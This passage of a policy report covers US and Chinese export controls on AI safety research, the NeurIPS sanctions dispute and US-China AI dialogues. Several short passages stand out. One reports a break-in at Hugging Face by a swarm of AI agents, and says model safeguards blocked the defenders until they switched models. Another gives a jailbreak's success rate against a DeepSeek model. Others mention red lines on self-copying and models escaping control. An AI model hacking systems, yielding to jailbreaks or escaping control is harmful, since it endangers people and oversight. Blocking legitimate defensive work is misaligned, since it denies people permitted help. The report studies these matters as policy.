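- The technology's owner, or whoever controls it, changes to a foreign party.
- The ministry specifically asks for registration.

The third case fits the sale of Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and later agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal. Rong Zhihui (2026), writing in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, thinks the case did a lot to shape China's AI export controls.

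The announcement does not require exporters to wait for approval after registering. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media commentary account, reports that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then released technology openly and licensed it abroad. But the account was defending the policy, and a university team's experience may differ from that of two large companies.

### Which models and agents the draft covers

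According to Rong, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first figure matches the one in the American rule on model weights, which BIS has since rescinded. The ranking test can cover a smaller model that performs unusually well, but a model in tenth place would stop meeting it as soon as another developer produced a better one.

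Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. ERNIE is closed, so its core technology would be restricted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the ranking test. The draft would have little effect on it because DeepSeek has already published the weights under a permissive licence. The same is true of the open versions of Kimi and Qwen.

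The draft has a separate test for training data. It would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and restrict those trained on "important data". These categories come from China's Data Security Law of 2021, which gives core data the strictest protection because of its importance to national security and the economy. Yuyuan Tantian says a model's size makes no difference under this test. A fairly small model could therefore need a licence because of its training data.

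For agents, the draft would restrict planning technology that can split a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on each step. An agent could meet the 90% threshold and still complete all 20 steps without a failure only about 12% of the time (0.9^20), if failures were independent.

Other tests, which also set minimum success rates, cover systems of at least 60 agents working together and agents that can choose among at least 200 outside tools. The draft would also restrict very fast decision-making systems that beat 90% of people at standard games. It would prohibit exports of high-performance agent technology designed specifically or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

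These tests could affect safety research on groups of agents, which Guest and Williams considered suitable for unofficial talks in 2024. A method that stops 60 agents from interfering with one another may help a system cross the threshold.

### Using a model and receiving it

The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson (商务部, 2026) said that the controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. A company can let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send queries) without exporting the model's technology. The same applies to lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

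Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export. A company can get an automatic licence to put the model on its own overseas cloud, where it keeps control, but would presumably need an ordinary licence to give the weights to a foreign evaluator.

The Chinese draft is clearer on remote use than the American position. BIS's older opinions also said that remote use was not normally an export, but Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic treated it as one. Under the draft, the American group could test a closed model in Shanghai by sending it questions, and the Shanghai laboratory would not need a licence to answer them. The group could not examine the model's internal workings this way, so the arrangement suits evaluations much better than interpretability research.

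### Public technology under the two systems

The announcement excludes AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. American rules have a similar exclusion for published information, but the two systems treat work that is not yet public differently.

| What the researcher wants to do | American rule | Chinese draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
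| Share AI technology that is already public | Outside the EAR, with narrow exceptions | Outside the new controls |
| Release new work openly | Outside the EAR if the work is unclassified and the researcher is free to publish | Open-sourcing a restricted technology is an export that can get an automatic licence |
| Send an unpublished method that is on no control list | Subject to the EAR, and some recipients need a licence | Outside the new controls |
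| Let foreigners query a hosted model | Not normally an export under older opinions, but now disputed | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Show listed technology to a foreign visitor | May be a deemed export | Not named as a case for registration |

The second row matters most for open science. An American researcher who is free to publish does not have to tell BIS, but a Chinese developer who wants to open-source a restricted model has to apply for a licence. The spokesperson said that approval would follow almost as soon as the developer reported the export, but did not say whether a researcher needs a licence before describing a restricted technology in a paper for the first time. China's exclusion covers papers that have made technology public, so it may not cover drafts, whereas the American exclusion clearly covers drafts meant for publication.

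An automatic licence also gives the government a way to slow or stop releases later. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the Commerce Ministry held consultations on limiting foreigners' ability to download Chinese weights. The October draft is much more permissive, and China has good reason to keep it that way. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that openly released models let developers around the world improve Chinese software, which partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips.

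American licensing depends heavily on the destination and the recipient. By contrast, the spokesperson said that the Chinese revision was not aimed at any country or organisation, although members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier treatment for some exports. Laboratories in Boston and Berlin would therefore face the same list.

It is less certain how the controls apply to foreign visitors. The catalogue deals with technology that leaves the country, but China's Export Control Law of 2020, which governs military and dual-use items, also covers supplying controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals. The law firm Han Kun (2026) notes that the two systems run in parallel and only partly overlap, so an exporter has to check both.

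### Unpublished safety methods

Safety research gets no specific exemption, but the spokesperson's list of exports that qualify for automatic licences includes work on international standards and joint research that uses overseas resources. A method that the Shanghai laboratory developed with the American group on computers in Boston might qualify as joint research. The Chinese draft would then be more permissive than American law for some private collaborations, because American law makes no special allowance for joint work that the partners intend to keep private.

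Whether the laboratory needs a licence depends on how closely the method is tied to a listed technology. A way of designing tests that works on any model is probably not part of a restricted model's core technology, but a training method that a company developed to make its largest closed model refuse dangerous requests could well be. The company might argue that the method would work equally well on a small model, but it would also have to explain how it had trained the large one. An interpretability finding that revealed how a closed model was built would be riskier still.

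The draft may cover some safety work regardless of the model used. It would prohibit exporting technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exporting AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities. A test of hacking skills may contain both kinds of technology, particularly if it comes with an elicitation method that makes a model much better at finding flaws. China has valuable technology to protect in this area. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

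The biomedical part of the draft may matter more for the pathogen test than the part on AI. The spokesperson said the draft would prohibit exports of technology relating to disease-causing microbes, to protect human health and China's biosecurity. If the test's answers explained a prohibited technique, the laboratory could not get a licence to send them. It could more safely send the test's general design and scoring method, which are also the parts the American group could most safely send to Shanghai.

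Hardware verification research is difficult to share under either country's export controls. The Chinese draft restricts design technology for relatively advanced AI chips, so a Chinese researcher might need a licence to show Americans how to make such a chip keep a trustworthy record of its computing. American researchers have the same problem when sharing confidential chip designs.

It is also unclear when an informal exchange becomes an export. The regulations behind the catalogue cover transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including transfers of technical secrets. They plainly cover selling a method to an American company, but explaining it to a colleague for free is a borderline case. Han Kun wrote in April that regulators were no longer looking only at changes of ownership. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether they must register, and Yuyuan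 Tantian reports that companies consulted on the draft now want clearer instructions on how to comply. A cautious laboratory would ask the ministry before sending an unpublished method for a restricted model.

### Test data and incident reports

China may restrict the export of data that accompanies a safety method even if it allows the method itself to be shared. Under the Data Security Law and its implementing rules, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad. Under rules that China's internet regulator issued in March 2024, an organisation does not have to treat data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have publicly listed the data as important. These rules also exempt academic cooperation data from the assessment if it contains no important data or personal information.

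The Shanghai laboratory could probably send ordinary test scores under that exemption. Records of real users' conversations with a chatbot would need more care, since they may contain personal information. An incident report could cause difficulties if it described a failure at a power company or a hospital, especially if it included operating data.

State-secrets law is harder to plan around, because a researcher may not know that something is secret. The revised law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A developer that supplied an AI system to a ministry might therefore be unable to report the system's failure abroad, even without naming the ministry. According to RANE, officials discussed in July whether to make stealing or leaking companies' private model technology an offence under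 the National Security Law. If they do, an engineer who described an unpublished safeguard without permission could face a national security charge as well as one for an export violation.

A brief incident summary without technical details would avoid many of these problems. But a lack of Chinese reports about government systems does not necessarily mean that there were no incidents.

### Limits on people

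Chinese rules on overseas investment now cover tacit knowledge. The State Council's 2026 regulations require investors to get permission before transferring restricted technology abroad by sending technical staff, giving guidance across borders or training people, as the law firm Zhong Lun (中伦, 2026) explains. They ban such transfers of prohibited technology altogether. A Chinese AI company that opened a safety laboratory in Singapore would have to consider what its engineers taught their new colleagues, as well as which files they took with them. The Chinese government evidently shares the House Select Committee's concern that people carry valuable know-how with them.

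These regulations apply to investors and do not stop an academic from attending a conference. But the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. This was reportedly guidance and not a formal ban, and it is unclear how many people it affected or whether it still applies. Xiao's proposal to hold technical discussions online would remove the need to travel, but a researcher who explained a restricted technology on a video call might still be exporting it.

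## University, laboratory and conference cases

In the best-known university cases, American authorities punished export violations involving drone data, a scientific instrument, animal pathogens, fruit flies and flight software. None of these cases involved AI safety research or a government objection to a published paper.

### Five penalties

| Case | Item | Recipient | Law | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
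| J. Reece Roth, University of Tennessee (convicted 2008) | Technical data from an Air Force drone project | Graduate students from China and Iran | Arms Export Control Act | Four years in prison |
| University of Massachusetts Lowell (2013) | A device for testing the atmosphere | Pakistan's space agency | EAR | $100,000, suspended |
| Princeton University (2021) | 37 shipments of animal pathogen strains | Research institutions in 15 countries, including China | EAR | $54,000 and two audits |
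| Indiana University (2024) | Genetically modified fruit flies | 30 institutions in 16 jurisdictions | EAR | One-year loss of some export privileges, suspended |
| Jonathan Soong, employee of a US contractor (sentenced 2023) | Aeronautics software developed by the Army | A Chinese university on the Entity List | EAR | 20 months in prison |

Roth's case comes closest to everyday university research. Roth studied ways of using plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control a drone in flight. An Air Force contract funded the work and restricted access to the technical data. Roth let the two students work with the data and took project files to China, although the university's export control officer had warned that the work was probably controlled. Prosecutors relied on the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military technology and is stricter than the EAR.

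Graduate students often turn such work into a thesis, but that did not help Roth, because he had accepted the sponsor's restrictions. An AI group that tested a military system on similar terms could not show the data to a Chinese student either, even if it hoped to publish later.

The device in the UMass Lowell case was not sensitive. The university could have sent it to most places without a licence because it was an EAR99 item, but the Pakistani agency was on the Entity List.

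In the Princeton case, by contrast, the recipients were unremarkable but the goods were controlled. BIS restricts the strains because of their possible use in chemical and biological weapons (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2024). It made the university hire an outside consultant for one of the audits, and could have suspended its export privileges for a year if it had not complied. The legal news site JD Supra noted that most of the recipients were in allied countries and that BIS never accused Princeton of bad intentions or of seriously threatening national security. The shipments were probably for medical research, but they still needed a licence.

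Indiana University's flies carried a gene for one part of the poison ricin. According to JD Supra, the protein they made could not produce the toxin, all the shipments together were worth less than $600, and no recipient was on the Entity List. The university still needed a licence for each of the 16 destinations. It reported its own violations to BIS, which agreed to waive the penalty if the university had no further violations for a year, trained its staff and gave talks on export controls to other researchers.

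These two cases would matter to the American group with the pathogen test if it moved from written questions to laboratory work. Suppose it tested whether a model helps beginners handle a real microbe, and the Shanghai laboratory offered to repeat the study. The group could publish the design freely but would need a licence to send a controlled strain to Shanghai.

Soong's case is the closest to AI research in another respect, because it involved software and AI researchers mostly share code. Soong worked for the Universities Space Research Association, which distributed the software under licence. He used an intermediary to hide a sale to Beihang University in Beijing. Baker Botts' *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of U.S. Contractor for Export Control Violations* reports that prosecutors declined to charge the association because it had promptly reported Soong, cooperated and fixed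 its procedures. The exclusion for published information did not cover the software because it was not public.

The most prominent criminal case about AI involved theft from a company. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

### Allegations, letters and a search

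Other researchers have come under suspicion without any finding that they exported anything illegally. Much of this scrutiny has come from the House Select Committee on China. *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties*, which it published with the education committee in September 2025, is about partnerships between American and Chinese universities. *Containment Breach*, published that December, accuses the Energy Department of failing to protect the research it funds, and counts more than 4,300 papers that department-funded scientists wrote with colleagues in China over two years.

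Mayer Brown notes that the reports urge agencies and universities to tighten their checks. The reports are not court findings, but they can still change what universities do. Around the time *CCP on the Quad* came out in 2024, Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, both said they would withdraw from joint institutes in Shenzhen.

On 19 February 2026 John Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor, citing a House report. The report alleged that the professor had worked on NASA-funded research with someone from the University of Science and Technology of China, which might break a law against NASA spending federal money on cooperation with China. It also said that the professor held a position at a high-pressure physics centre belonging to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, the weapons institute whose scientists Hecker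 visited in 1994. Both the academy and the centre are on the Entity List.

The letters added that the professor had acknowledged Energy Department support in about 58 co-authored papers, 31 of them written with the centre. As Mayer Brown describes them, the letters allege a possible breach of a funding law but do not report a criminal charge or a finding that the professor illegally exported anything. The papers were public, and Moolenaar and Grassley's complaint was about who had funded the work and who else employed the professor.

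Even less is public about XiaoFeng Wang, a computer scientist at Indiana University who studied security and privacy. On 28 March 2025 federal agents searched Wang's two homes, and the university dismissed him the same day. The FBI confirmed the search but gave no reason. The university had reportedly been asking whether Wang had failed to disclose Chinese research funding. Wang's lawyer said soon afterwards that neither Wang nor his wife had been arrested and that they knew of no pending charges. A search warrant means a judge saw grounds to look for evidence of a crime, but it does not establish that anyone committed one or that the suspected crime involved exports.

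Hiding a tie to China can be an offence even when the tie is legal. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about a Chinese talent programme and of related tax offences. Prosecutors have also dropped such cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022.

### The NeurIPS ban

In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading AI conferences, tried to keep Chinese researchers' papers out of the open literature, which no prosecutor had tried to do. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that Chinese researchers presented more papers there that year than Americans did, and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

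An American foundation runs NeurIPS. On 23 March it published a handbook saying that it could not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described this as the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance.

The trouble arose because the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers many more restrictions than the conference had to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Besides the SDN list, the tool includes lists with much lighter consequences, such as one that stops Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies with military or surveillance ties. Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the facial-recognition companies Megvii and CloudWalk are on that investment list. The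 list does not forbid Americans to review their papers, but anyone who followed the handbook would have concluded that the companies were banned. Reuters noted that Huawei had previously sponsored the conference.

Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation told their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work for it, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS. It added that researchers applying for CAST-funded projects could not list papers from NeurIPS 2026 among their main achievements.

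That was narrower than some reports suggested. A researcher could lose travel money and an advantage in one kind of application, but CAST said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would still recognise the academic influence of such papers if Chinese scientific societies had evaluated them fairly.

Some people outside China joined the protest. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, refused to review papers for the conference. Others suggested that the foundation leave the United States.

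NeurIPS backed down on the day CAST issued its statement. Baptista reported for Reuters that it had returned to its earlier practice of excluding only organisations on the SDN list. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to impose restrictions beyond those the law required.

NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* contains the corrected rule. The foundation treats peer review, editing and publishing as "services", which it may not provide to anyone on the SDN list. It also excludes people and institutions it reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with a listed organisation. Huawei's researchers can submit papers under this rule. The page still places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which suggests that conference organisers find sanctions law hard to get right even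 when correcting a mistake about it.

The law may not require even this much. In 2004 the same Treasury office reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under American embargoes. That decision concerned whole countries and did not settle what a conference may do for a listed organisation. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that the organisers should at least say whether they had asked for an exemption.

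CAST did not lift its measures after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared that others in China would consider it "politically incorrect" and that it would hurt their careers.

But the boycott was far from complete. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Yisen Wang of Peking University is a tutorial chair, and the organising committee also includes someone from the Chinese company Ant Group. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is due to speak on 8 December. He would be the first serving scholar at a university or research institute in mainland China to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

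IJCAI, another international AI conference, offers some evidence of how much Chinese researchers heed their professional bodies. The China Computer Federation lowered the conference's rating from A to B, and Chinese universities use these ratings in promotions. Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting in Germany, over 60% of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. A lower rating is a much milder signal than a boycott in a dispute with the United States, so NeurIPS may have lost more Chinese papers.

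### Huawei and the IEEE in 2019

Seven years earlier the IEEE, the engineering association involved in the cryptography disputes, had made a similar mistake under a different law. On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. The IEEE responded on 22 May by barring Huawei's employees from reviewing and editing papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reports that the China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with the IEEE.

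The IEEE said it had only wanted to protect its members and volunteers from legal risk. It asked the US government what the law required and learned that export controls did not cover its publishing, according to Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. It let the reviewers back on 2 June, eleven days after the ban.

The new guidance in IEEE (2019) allows employees of a listed company to attend conferences that are open to the public, present their work, submit articles, review other people's and edit journals. They may also join technical mailing lists if the discussion is open or has a public archive. But the association warned that technical information sent to such a person's email address may fall under the EAR, and it offered no advice on private conversations. A Huawei engineer could therefore review an American's paper through the journal, but the American would need to consult a lawyer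 before explaining an unpublished method to the same engineer in private.

The IEEE and NeurIPS both started with a ban wider than the law required and dropped it after Chinese protests. Their final rules differ because they deal with different US government lists. The IEEE could welcome people from organisations on the Entity List because the EAR exempts open publication. NeurIPS still excludes those on the SDN list because it reads the Treasury's sanctions as covering the work of publishing a paper, regardless of its content.

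The NeurIPS handbook would have kept a safety researcher at Huawei from sharing a finding in the least risky way, by publishing it at the conference. A paper on how to detect deception in a model is available to everyone at once, and reviewers can check it. The handbook would not have stopped the same researcher from explaining the method privately to an American friend.

### What the penalties follow from

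The five penalties involved controlled materials, listed recipients, private software and the terms of a contract. Lieber was convicted for concealment, and the Stanford letters concern federal money and a second affiliation. The government did not punish any of these people or universities for making a result public.

That is reassuring for researchers, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because published information is outside the EAR and BIS could hardly have brought a case about it. The cases suggest that officials respect this limit. They don't show whether published research has helped China's armed forces, because such help would not have broken export law.

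Investigators do use publications as evidence. Congressional staff found thousands of collaborations by searching papers for American funding and Chinese co-authors, and the Stanford letters rely on the same kind of count. An author who names every sponsor and colleague is easier to investigate than one who has the same ties but doesn't disclose them. If universities treat a long list of Chinese co-authors as a warning sign, some researchers may leave names off their papers, which would make the actual collaboration harder to see.

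Federal grant conditions may become a more common source of trouble. Mayer Brown warns that a university that breaks the new security conditions in its grants could face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that also lets private whistleblowers sue. A safety group that published everything and exported nothing controlled could still be liable if its university gave the government a false account of its Chinese partners.

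The American group with the pathogen test can lower its risk a good deal by checking the recipient against the lists, keeping controlled strains and restricted code out of the package, reading its grant conditions and disclosing its partners. These routine steps would have prevented most of the violations in the table. They would not have helped a Huawei author affected by the NeurIPS handbook, because that author had done nothing wrong.

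### Caution beyond the law

Organisations have a reason to restrict too much. A conference that rejects a paper it could legally have accepted harms the author and may face a protest, but wrongly accepting one could lead to a fine for the conference or prison for its staff. The IEEE mentioned both penalties in its guidance. The same pressure helps explain why Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026.

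Individual researchers weigh similar risks. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China of seeing "very few, if any, collaborations" between the two countries. Ren said that people now worry whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university, whose research is all public, said that "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe. The professor's department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

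These are the impressions of a few people, but some data support them. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that Chinese-American partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Global research networks are increasingly forming one cluster around China and another around the United States.

Fear of export law cannot explain all of this. Scientists also blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018 and mostly ended up targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. China's research system has also grown quickly, so its scientists have more potential partners at home. Joint work continues, especially in AI safety, where China remains the United States' most frequent partner.

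Visa refusals can stop people from meeting even where American law does not apply. For the IJCAI meeting in Germany, 669 people from China registered, more than from any other country, but a reporter saw far fewer of them there. An organiser said the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many visa applications.

Caution on the Chinese side could have a more lasting effect. A scientist involved in one Chinese AI conference told The Wire China that, after the NeurIPS dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of such conferences how to make them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that researchers in China could not always tie their fate "to rules formulated by others". Stronger Chinese conferences would be good for science, but if Chinese safety researchers presented their best work mainly at home and in Chinese, fewer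 Americans would read it.

Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks both sides would lose if exchange were restricted. He notes that Western researchers invented the neural network design behind today's language models, and that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen have since changed other practices across the industry. These examples concern capability. A supporter of restriction might take them as proof that open exchange helps a rival, but they also show American companies learning from Chinese ones.

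### What enforcement misses

Supporters of tighter rules can reply that the small number of penalties is a poor measure of how much knowledge reaches China. The authorities did not check for a private transfer in each of the Pentagon-funded collaborations that House staff found, and legal transfers of the kind Stoff described never appear in enforcement records.

The way cases come to light supports this reply. Indiana University reported its own fruit fly shipments, and Soong's employer reported him. The government might never have found out otherwise. Shipments also leave invoices and customs records, while conversations usually leave no record. Investigators are therefore likely to detect exports like the fruit flies but miss a visitor who spends a summer learning how a laboratory gets the most out of a model.

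The record of penalties is therefore poor evidence that little information leaks. It does not support restricting published papers either, because the transfers that investigators miss are private. A ban on joint papers would stop the exchanges that investigators can most easily examine, but people could still pass on unpublished methods in conversation.

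## What Chinese and American researchers and officials exchange now

Chinese and American safety researchers mostly exchange things that anyone can download. They read each other's papers, use each other's public tests and datasets, and sometimes write papers together. Experts from the two countries also meet in private, and in September 2026 their governments opened an AI dialogue. It is much harder to find a case where any of this changed how a company tests or protects its models.

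### Papers, tests and datasets

China has been the United States' most frequent partner on AI safety papers since 2017, although the two countries' joint work in AI as a whole peaked in 2019. These counts, by Bucknall and colleagues and by Marina Zhang, do not record what the co-authors exchanged. A joint paper may come from two laboratories that ran the experiments together, or from a doctoral student who moved from Beijing to Boston halfway through the work.

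Chinese researchers also seem to be publishing more about the dangers of the most advanced models. Such publications reportedly rose 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The significance of that increase depends on which papers count as frontier safety research and how fast Chinese AI research as a whole grew over the same period.

Chinese evaluators already use British and American tests. The best example of foreign influence on a Chinese company is *Nature*'s peer review of DeepSeek's paper about its R1 model. After comments from the referees, DeepSeek added details to the paper, including some about the model's safety. The version published in September 2025 came with results on several public safety tests. But R1 had been available to download for eight months by then, so the results came too late to affect its release.

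Some safety work also goes from China to the United States. In 2023 a group at Peking University published BeaverTails, a collection of more than 300,000 questions and answers labelled as safe or harmful. IBM later used it, without anyone having to negotiate the transfer, as one of the tests for Granite Guardian, a model that screens the inputs and outputs of other models.

American developers could also learn from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the company first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the team then switched to the openly released Chinese model mentioned earlier. Delangue runs a platform for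 open models and has an interest in telling this story, but it suggests that safeguards against hackers can also obstruct the people trying to stop them.

American officials publish safety results on Chinese models too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek could have used that finding to improve its safeguards. But the Commerce Department presented the report as a warning against relying on foreign AI, so Chinese readers had reason to see it as an attack.

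### What the expert meetings produced

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agree on public statements. The first four asked for the following:

| Meeting | Main request |
| --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
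| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments should prepare for AI emergencies and fund independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give assurances of safety before release, and countries should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify |

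The statements contain no technical methods, so they transfer no capability. Their red lines may have influenced Shanghai AI Lab, which judges models against "red lines" for intolerable danger and "yellow lines" for early warning. But American companies had published similar thresholds before the Beijing meeting, and the laboratory could have taken the idea from them.

Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts for low-profile talks in Geneva twice in 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue since 2019, which has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. In October 2026, Brookings hosted a discussion of practical ways to hold an AI dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

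A glossary is useful because two officials who mean different things by "loss of control" cannot agree on when to warn each other about it. The participants keep these meetings private, which helps them speak freely, but outsiders therefore cannot check claims that the talks are useful or that they leak technical detail.

About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The report reviews published research, so it can help good methods spread faster, but it does not give China or the United States access to anything secret.

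National institutes test models together, mostly without China. The United States is a member of a network of government AI safety institutes that began work in San Francisco in November 2024, but China is not. In one exercise, the members tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, without a Chinese institute. Chinese evaluators can read the results, but they can't argue with colleagues over why two laboratories got different scores from the same model, which is the part of joint testing that teaches the most.

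### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The Biden administration never held a second round, but in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

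Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. The newspaper that published Chow's article reported an agreement to start a new round of talks, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed a dialogue without formalising it.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Sheehan had said such a dialogue should exclude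 them. China's Commerce Ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, despite the earlier meeting in Geneva.

Four days later Trump received Xi at the White House. That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi then said in front of him that AI must always stay under human control. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

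That changed within hours, when both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On AI, the summit produced only an agreement to talk and to build a channel, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions it left unresolved. Two days after the announcement, Xinhua quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson saying that China was ready to continue the dialogue.

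Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the closest either government has come to offering what the Shanghai laboratory wants in the pathogen example. "Best practices" could mean a detailed method for drawing out a model's abilities, or a short presentation on why testing matters.

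Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting during new friction over AI chips, after Washington tightened its rules on them that week. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, this extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how far, because in an interview he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major operations (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen, 2026).

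On 24 November, Caixin still described the promised dialogue as due that month, and neither government seems to have announced any results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The incident channel

Both governments have agreed to the channel but have published almost nothing about how it would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear who would decide whether a threat is serious. If each government sets its own threshold, each can stay silent about its most embarrassing failures without breaking any promise.

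The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian has published the most detailed list of what remains to be settled. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss") says the two sides should first agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had not been enough time in September to discuss specifics.

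The break-in at Hugging Face would fit Yuyuan Tantian's list, which includes models that escape or get out of control. It might not fit the American proposal, which covers threats to national security, because the victim was a private company. Governments can share only what they know about, and Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left out private companies. Their leaders may be willing to take part. In September Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a global alert system.

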